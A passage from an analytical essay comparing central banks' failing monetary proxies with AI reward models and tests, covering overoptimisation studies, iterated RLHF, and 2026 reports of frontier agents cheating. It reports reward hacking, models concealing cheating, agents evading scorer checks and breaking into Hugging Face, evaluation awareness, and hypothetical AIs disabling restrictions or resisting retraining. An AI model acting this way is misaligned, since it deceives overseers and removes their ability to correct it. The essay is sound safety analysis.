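Even when retraining converges, the stable point may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues use an example in which a prediction affects the chance of an event. With numbers added, suppose that for one group of people the chance is

chance = 0.6 + 0.3 × (prediction − 0.5)

and that the other half of the population is a mirror image. If the model predicts 0.643, the chance is 0.643, so the prediction is exactly right and retraining leaves it alone. But a prediction of 0.75 does better. The chance is then only 0.675, so the model overstates it, yet the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225. The exaggerated prediction makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict.

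A model can reduce its errors by learning how people behave now or by making their behaviour more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. A central bank steers on purpose, but towards low inflation rather than small forecast errors. Whether an optimal model benefits anyone depends on whether its loss measures what people care about.

The gap can be large, as it is for Sargent and Söderström's government in the earlier example. Its choices of inflation follow the wheat formula with α at 0.5 and c at 2.5. They converge as fast as the first column of wheat forecasts, but to 5% inflation. The government wanted to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. That sum is 50 at 5% inflation and would have been 25 at zero inflation, so the convergence of the refitting process was no sign of a good policy.

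If people respond weakly, the two points must be close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when an observation moves by one unit. A weak response also makes the optimal point easier to look for directly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the loss after people respond has a single lowest point if ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the data meet a restriction on how they change from one model to another.

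But even an easy search requires trying other models. Anyone can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to current data, but those data generally don't show how people would respond to a different model, so they aren't enough to confirm that the current one is best. For a central bank, trying other models means trying other policies on the whole economy.

### How forecasting an economy differs

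Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences between performative prediction and the older theory of economic forecasting. First, a machine-learning developer chooses among models of a limited form, and perhaps none of them could predict perfectly even if nobody saw the predictions, so stable and optimal points can differ. Second, in the older theory a forecast could change only the outcome, while in performative prediction it can also change the model's inputs, as when a loan applicant closes a credit card to get a better score. Third, an economic forecast is a single number that affects everybody, while a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people respond to their own.

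The first two differences are clearer in theory than in the monetary cases. Central banks also used equations of a limited form, and a Phillips curve without expected inflation led to a stable point that was far from optimal. Under the corset, banks and companies changed what counted as a deposit, so the information going into the model changed too. The difference in scale matters more in practice. A lender with 100,000 customers can learn a lot about their responses from one version of its model, but a central bank gets only one new figure for national inflation each month, and that figure also reflects everything else that happened in the economy.

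### What the theorems leave out

The basic theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. The British and American cases broke this assumption. Far more lending escaped the corset in its third round than in its first, after banks and companies had years to learn how to avoid it. In the United States, NOW accounts and money market funds gave people ways to respond that had not existed when economists fitted the original M1 equation.

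Hardt extends the theory to responses that change over time. If the feedback stays weak enough, the starting model eventually stops affecting the result of retraining, so an early mistake does no permanent harm. But the stable point may keep moving, and then the model can only follow it. Its lag depends on how quickly people invent new responses, and a central bank can't learn that speed from old data.

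The theorems also take the loss as given, although in several cases the goal was hard to measure. Suppose the recorded price of wheat is always 2 below the true price. With α at −0.5 and c at 15, the forecast and the recorded price both settle at 8.67, so the error appears to be zero, but the true price is 10.67. The American authorities had a similar problem in the 1960s when they misjudged potential output, because no refit aimed at the wrong unemployment rate would have corrected the mistake.

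Finally, these theorems assume that whoever refits the model is trying only to reduce the loss each round. The people who chose and corrected the monetary proxies also had other aims. In Britain, these included restraining public spending and limiting the Bank of England's say over interest rates. The theorems therefore can't predict where a process like that will settle, or whether the people running it will admit that the proxy has failed.

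## Correcting AI training proxies: the evidence so far

AI developers refit their proxies too, and researchers can study the process in experiments where they decide in advance what the true goal is. What developers want from a chatbot or a coding assistant is useful and honest work, but nobody can judge that by hand millions of times. Developers therefore train on a proxy. For conversation this is usually a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to score a system's answers. For programming it is often an automated test that checks whether the code works. The loop runs like this:

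1. Judges compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices.
2. Training adjusts the AI system so that its answers score higher.
3. Developers look for answers that score well but are bad.
4. They correct the measure, with new comparisons or a stricter test, and train again.

A reward model's scores predict which answer a judge will prefer:

chance that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

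If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 73%. These predictions can be very accurate for the kinds of answers the judges saw but poor for the unusual answers that emerge later in training. Developers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing what the measure was meant to capture. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that people who test finished models have to watch for this too.

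### A proxy that nobody corrects

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a "gold" judge and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and used those as proxies. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from its scores, the gold score followed

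gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the system's answers have moved from where they started, α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5. It falls to 0.8 when d is 10 and drops below zero soon after d passes 12.

Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. A larger system trained on the proxy did not exploit it more than a smaller one, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formula might fail for systems that could.

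Some of the proxy's error is random noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers that scored well by luck. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, about half of any gain in the score is luck. In the simplest cases, this slows improvement without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

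New comparisons can correct the second problem but not the first. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, should raise the gold score by β × d × log k. The table continues the example with d = 10.

| Rounds | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 9.1 |

Each doubling adds about 2.8 points, so each extra round helps less than the one before. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies unlimited gains. It was also a prediction, since Gao and colleagues had not run the loop themselves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no law for the effect of the amount of comparison data, which is what a developer adds in each round. The paper examines how much training a given amount of this data can support.

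Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance where the turning point lies, so developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise. Gao and colleagues' results partly contradict this. They also studied a simpler method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They fitted a formula to data on up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the predictions matched the results well. But they could do this only because they had defined the gold score. Developers who want real helpfulness have no such score, so Maier, Maier and David's argument is stronger outside the laboratory. However, it mostly leaves out retraining, which might move the turning point.

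### Four rounds of correction

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, though here too a large reward model, the gold judge, stood in for the humans. The system in training had 410 million parameters, very small by current standards. In each round, the latest version of the system wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold judge chose between them, and a new reward model learned from those choices. They repeated nearly every variant eight times with different random starting points.

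Correction mostly worked, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once d, the distance the system had moved, passed about 14. In the fourth round, it was still positive at that distance. Reward models trained on the comparisons from every round did best. Using only the newest comparisons was less effective, as was combining old and new reward models, although combining them worked better with larger models.

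The gains shrank after three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after four. Comparing only the average scores would miss part of the problem, because even when the proxy and gold averages were close, their distributions differed once training had moved the system far enough.

A developer also has to decide what to do with a system that has already learned to exploit the old proxy. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by discarding it and restarting each round from the original system. When they kept training the same system instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The restarted version improved every round with the same method of choosing comparisons, so the data did not cause the failure. Starting each round partway between the old system and the newly trained one produced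 steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst cases. Correcting the proxy therefore did not reliably fix a system already trained on the old one. Restarting avoids this problem but also discards anything useful the system learned.

This experiment was easier than real training in that the gold judge's score could not be wrong, because it was the goal by definition. Human judges make mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More rounds of feedback from the same judges could make such a trick more convincing. Four rounds are also too few to show whether the remaining gap would level off or keep shrinking.

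### Automated repair of known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do the correcting. They built the agents with Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, and gave them ten failures to work on. These included deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open model and testing the results on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured

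share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve. Methods were also rejected if they made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

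Because the agents could tune their methods to these benchmarks, Chen and colleagues kept another one hidden. The agents' top-ranked method improved the model on that benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the separate simulated conversations designed to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that several different measures are harder to exploit than one.

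This is good evidence that correction can work when someone has identified a failure and can measure it. But the improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring reward hacking back.

In a further test, an agent built with Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for that audit score, so the 65% is less convincing than the results on the hidden benchmark.

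The agents sometimes exploited their own measure. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Developers can also repair the tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated system that searches benchmarks for loopholes and helps close them. On four benchmarks, it cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, though that figure can't include undiscovered loopholes.

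### Cheating in stronger models

The most capable models of 2026 still cheated, sometimes so often that their abilities were hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to try to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

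| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

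Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that an AI judge was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating in programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests helped only a little.

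The most serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they could not pass honestly.

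METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their results, and they put great effort into evading that check, although OpenAI had never implemented it as far as METR could tell. A developer who corrects a measure therefore can't assume that a capable system will respond only to the measure as written.

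METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. The incident also happened during a test. It shows what the agents did after training, but not whether another round of correction would have prevented that behavior.

### Does cheating spread?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to misbehavior beyond the task that had the loophole. When a model learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from Anthropic's real training, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Standard safety training, based on chat-style questions, made the model behave well on similar questions. The model still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who checked only the chat results would have wrongly concluded that the training had solved the problem.

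Anthropic found that preventing the cheating reduced these wider effects, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but the behaviour no longer spread in the same way, perhaps because the model had not learned to associate cheating with breaking rules. This approach limits the wider effects but does not correct the proxy.

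A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Lower rates at the end of 2026

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published more encouraging figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates for several models, and Gray Swan's page adds the rate for Gemini 4 Neon.

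| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range suggests that developers can train capable models that don't cheat often, and that some have become much better at preventing cheating. OpenAI went from the highest detected rate in METR's tests in June to the lowest in Gray Swan's, although the two tests used different tasks. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about 80 cheated runs daily. The rate could also be higher on impossible tasks like the ones that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

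In June, METR had said that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI could detect it. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, since penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to hide them. The incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. An outside test before release can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that hides it well, and METR thinks that investigators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out.

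## Where the monetary record carries over to AI and where it does not

The history of central banking makes cheating by AI systems look less alarming. Monetary proxies failed repeatedly, but officials noticed, usually late, and replaced them, and inflation ended up lower. Central banks managed without ever finding a proxy that was safe to follow blindly.

This argument for hope doesn't depend on refitting, which often failed. It depends on people who can see when the final goal is being harmed and who have the power to drop the proxy, as the Fed dropped M1 in October 1982. If AI developers can still do both, a gap between proxy and goal should be expensive and embarrassing but not catastrophic. Some researchers who worry about catastrophe accept part of this. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write that most known examples of reward hacking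 are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

### Goodhart's Curse

The opposing argument is that even if a proxy U is right on average about the true goal V, searching for the options with the highest U will tend to find ones where U is too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, named this problem in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

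The entry gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a bad option about 90% of the time. On average, the best-looking bad option will seem to be worth about $96. Widening the search to 500 bad options raises that figure to about $284, though the option's true value is still −$20.

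The result in this example depends heavily on the bad options also having the largest errors. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly written out the conditions for the curse, and credits Scott Garrabrant with a case where it does little harm. If U and V are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes this more precise by showing that Goodhart's law is very weak when the proxy's errors are normally distributed. When extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the top-scoring options get worse as their scores rise.

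Rare errors also explain why a proxy can work for years and then fail. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand. With the same reward model, a search over ten answers will find such an answer about 1% of the time, while a search over 10,000 will almost always find one.

Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI treats U as an estimate and keeps improving it from people's reactions, the rule for improving U can be wrong too. In his example, an AI learns human values using a formal definition based on human brains. At first it is unsure what the definition implies, so it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty, and concludes that people want heroin. It then no longer considers shouts of "stop!" relevant. This would be a serious problem for refitting, because the system stops accepting corrections while it is still wrong.

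### Four ways for a proxy to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

| Type | What goes wrong | Monetary example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses lucky errors | Picking the aggregate with the best record | Keeping the highest-scoring of many answers |
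| Extremal | The proxy enters a range where the old relation fails | A labour market past the bend in the Phillips curve | Answers unlike any the reward model learned from |
| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the link | Overfunding, which held £M3 down | Safety training that improves only chat-style answers |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | The bill leak | Agents that try to evade a scorer's checks |

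The match is loose, since many monetary failures don't belong in the table. For example, an oil shock can break an equation that nobody is optimising. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Lucas originally discussed.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" argues that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how hard the proxy is optimised. By that standard, most monetary proxies were optimised only lightly, since neither the Fed in the 1970s nor the Bundesbank put hitting its money target first. This considerably weakens the hopeful argument from the monetary record, which contains few cases in which anyone optimised a proxy hard. The best example is the corset, which badly distorted the £M3 figures within two years.

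### Comparisons already in print

Writers on AI have mostly borrowed Goodhart's sentence without the history behind it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and they admit in their discussion of related work that their claims lack grounding in the economics literature.

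Two papers from 2026 use economics more directly. *XChoice* applies the Lucas critique to tests of whether AI systems make choices as people do. A system may match people's choices today but weigh the options differently, so the match could disappear when prices or constraints change. The paper proposes estimating those weights, much as economists look for deep parameters. *Alignment as Institutional Design* draws on the economists Coase, Alchian and Cheung. It argues that correcting a system's behaviour has structural limits, which matter more as systems become more capable and autonomous. It also argues that developers should redesign the institutions around the system. This fits the monetary cases fairly well, since the repairs that lasted usually changed the regime.

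Goodhart has made a comparison of his own. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a model fitted to honest data and then used on people who can manipulate what it sees. A lender, for instance, might predict how reliable borrowers are from the savings they report:

prediction = constant + 2 × reported savings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that overstating savings by a units raises a borrower's prediction by 2a points and takes effort or risk equivalent to 2a² points. The borrower does best at a = 0.5, which makes the prediction one point too high. A lender who knows these amounts can subtract one point from everybody's prediction and be as accurate as before. Borrowers will still overstate their savings, because anyone who stopped would look worse than the rest, so each bears effort or risk equivalent to 0.5 points and gains nothing.

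The lender makes this correction before any manipulated data arrive, so it is closer to Lucas's remedy than to refitting. The lender also has to know what overstating costs borrowers. If a new app cut that cost to a quarter, borrowers would overstate by 2 units and the prediction would be four points too high, so a lender who still subtracted one point would be off by three. More capable AI systems will probably also find it easier to exploit proxies, and developers have no good way of knowing how much easier. Hennessy and Goodhart wrote about people who respond to a finished model, whereas in AI, training also shapes the system itself around the proxy.

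### The corset beside a patched reward model

A hypothetical example helps compare the two kinds of response. Judges prefer answers with references, a reward model learns this preference, and the system being trained starts inventing references. The table traces the repair of this problem alongside the corset.

| Step | Corset | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Banks bid for wholesale deposits and lend too much | The system invents references |
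| Patch | The Bank of England penalises growth in interest-bearing deposits | Developers add comparisons in which invented references lose |
| Response | Banks guarantee bills, which don't count as deposits | The system cites real works that don't support its claims |
| Detection | Analysts add up the bills | Experts look up the references |
| Possible next patch | Penalise the bills too | Penalise references that don't support the claim |
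| Likely next response | Companies lend directly to one another | The system cites works that judges can't easily check |
| Undoing it | The Bank ends the corset | Developers discard the system and restart from an earlier version |

Both patches penalize one route but not a close substitute. The corset could double a bank's cost of funding a loan, but it did not penalize guaranteed bills. Suppose a reference of any kind originally adds two points to an answer's score. Under the formula for reward models, an answer with an invented reference has an 88% predicted chance of beating the same answer without one. If the patch instead deducts three points for an invented reference, that chance falls to about 5%. A real but irrelevant reference still adds two points, so an answer with one keeps the 88% chance.

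A more worrying parallel is the Bank's fear that penalising bills too would push the lending out of its sight. Developers who keep tightening a reward model face the same danger, because each patch removes the exploits they can see and leaves the ones they can't. The Bank could stop adding penalties and wait for the business to return to the banks' books, but if a developer stops patching, the reward model still rewards irrelevant references.

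### What the responders want, and who measures the goal

British banks wanted profit, and £M3 moved as a side effect. Once a bank had found a profitable way round the corset, it gained nothing by distorting the money figures further. AI training has no such stopping point, because it reinforces any behaviour that scores higher, even if that behaviour serves no other purpose. This difference supports the pessimists' view and makes the corset a mild example of what optimisation can do to a proxy.

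The AI case differs in ways that partly answer this. Companies wanted to borrow regardless of what the Bank measured, so the pressure to get around the corset existed before the scheme began and continued after it ended. In the reward-model example, the pressure to invent references comes from the score itself. If developers stop rewarding references and restart from an earlier version, the new system has no remaining incentive to invent them. Training also reinforces only what a system tries, so a loophole it never finds does no harm.

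The difference in how the goal is measured also supports the pessimists, at least for work that is hard to check. Banks could distort £M3 but had no control over the price index, so when money figures and prices disagreed in 1980–81, officials had a second source of evidence that the banks could not distort. An AI system produces the answers that people or other models judge, and those answers can mislead them, as the robotic hand did by appearing to grasp a ball.

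For ordinary products, developers often have an outside check similar to the price index central banks use. Code that passes its tests but crashes will lose customers, even if the reward model scores it highly. It is much harder to find an outside check on whether a system's safety research is honest, or whether the system would behave the same way with more power. Developers therefore risk getting good feedback on everyday failures and poor feedback on the failures that matter most for catastrophic risk.

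### Speed, copies and resets

Central banks took years to recognise some failures, while developers can retrain a model in days or weeks. This speed seems to favour the optimists, although exploits also appear faster in AI. In the corset's third round, the Bank took 15 months to publish figures for the bill leak, but they were still useful because the leak was still growing. A training run can generate thousands of answers before anyone reads a sample. Developers need to find an exploit before it does damage, and they can inspect a system at leisure before release, which no central bank could do with a banking system.

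Much of that advantage disappears after release. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems can change in days, while organisations, laws and skills take months or years. They object to training against frozen reward models when people, institutions and other AI systems will adapt to whatever developers release. In their imagined example, reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Each system does well on its own objective, so a developer who checked only that objective would find nothing to correct.

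The optimists' best argument is that developers can copy and reset an AI system. The Fed could not rerun 1979 with a different rule, and the government in Sargent's model could not learn what zero inflation would do without trying it on the whole country. A developer can train ten copies on ten versions of a proxy, compare the results and discard nine. This offers a way out of the experimentation trap and lets developers look for the optimal point without subjecting the public to every attempt. They can also examine a system's internal workings, whereas the Bank had to infer a company's intentions from its balance sheet.

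Copies are useful only if they behave in a test as they would in real use. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that some adjust their behaviour to look safer. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was unsure whether current methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. This is a form of Lucas's problem. If a system treats testing and release as different regimes, test data can't show how it will behave after release. The advantage still favours the optimists, but it shrinks as systems get better at recognising tests.

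### Whether mistakes stay recoverable

The monetary errors of the 1970s were costly, but the economy kept working well enough for central banks to try another policy. Whether people could also try again after AI errors depends partly on how much damage those errors could do.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that separates the cases. Suppose we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require

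2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A system that maximises only happiness ends up with happiness at x = 4.25 and beauty at y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if it started with 3 of each, but a slight rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the system would reduce beauty by ten more units and increase happiness by less than 0.1.

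Neth uses this to criticise a well-known theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that maximising a proxy drives everything it omits to its lowest possible value. The theorem implies a disaster only if that lowest value is bad enough, and it does not show how quickly the system gets there. The harm central banks could do was fairly limited. A bad money target could cause a recession, but it could not take away people's food or their ability to vote the government out. The harm was also limited in most reward hacking experiments, where the worst outcome was a useless answer. The worst outcome would be much more harmful for a system that runs power grids or designs viruses.

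Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from an agent's competence. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on outages and periodic tests. If it acts at random, it will probably never get a change accepted. A very capable agent could raise its reward in some extreme way that ruins what people wanted from the grid. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, and that a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information from its designer. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

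Because the result assumes a fixed objective, it leaves some room for refitting, which changes the objective and adds information each round. But the system still works towards its current objective between corrections, so the result becomes more relevant as systems can do more damage before the next correction. Monetary policy works slowly, which delayed the evidence of mistakes but also gave people time to react. Trivedi and colleagues add that societies can settle into bad arrangements that habits and dependence on infrastructure make difficult or impossible to leave. This point therefore supports the optimists about today's chatbots and the pessimists about systems with wide control and little supervision.

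The last difference is that banks could not stop the Bank of England from changing the rules or raising interest rates, whereas a powerful enough AI might be able to stop the people controlling it. Banks could lobby the authorities or move business abroad, and after 1979 they did move some of it. Kovarik and colleagues argue that any restriction on such an AI exists in the same world that the AI acts on, so the AI might work through people, copy itself elsewhere, disable the restriction, or do something nobody foresaw. Banks used versions of the first two against the corset, even though they were not trying to escape control altogether.

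So far the incidents are closer to banking than to this scenario. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to evade checks, but outsiders could investigate them afterwards, and OpenAI could still decide what to train next. That favours the optimists for now, but it would no longer do so if a system could prevent its own retraining, because their argument depends on people being able to correct the system.

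### What each side can reply

An optimist can reply that most of these objections concern extreme optimisation, which developers can avoid. The Bundesbank kept its proxy for 24 years by not pushing it hard. Developers could likewise limit optimisation, keep independent measures, and stop when the proxy and the goal diverge. Pessimists also still have to show that real reward models make the kind of extreme errors that make more search harmful, because in Garrabrant's case searching harder keeps helping.

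A pessimist can answer that the Bundesbank had no rival trying to reach a higher number, whereas AI companies compete on scores and have strong reasons to optimise further. The six monetary cases also come from rich countries whose authorities stayed in control throughout. Including Germany in 1923, when the central bank printed money for a government that couldn't pay its bills, would make the sample much less reassuring about whether institutions notice problems in time. As Kovarik and colleagues point out, nobody should test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident it is false, so the lack of disasters so far is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

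Some observations would help decide between them. Gao and colleagues compared systems of two sizes and found that the larger exploited a reward model no more than the smaller. If the same held across many sizes, including the most capable systems, it would count heavily against Goodhart's Curse as a practical worry. If the true score began to fall after less training in stronger systems, that would support the curse. It would also help to know whether the time it takes to discover a new exploit is shrinking relative to the time a system needs to do serious harm with it.

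Falling rates of cheating, such as those Gray Swan reported, fit both views, because the systems may be cheating less or may only have learned to avoid detection. If people with full access to a developer's records and models kept finding as little cheating as the public tests do, the optimists would have the better explanation. If they found cheating at the old rate, the tests would have stopped tracking what they were meant to measure, as £M3 did.
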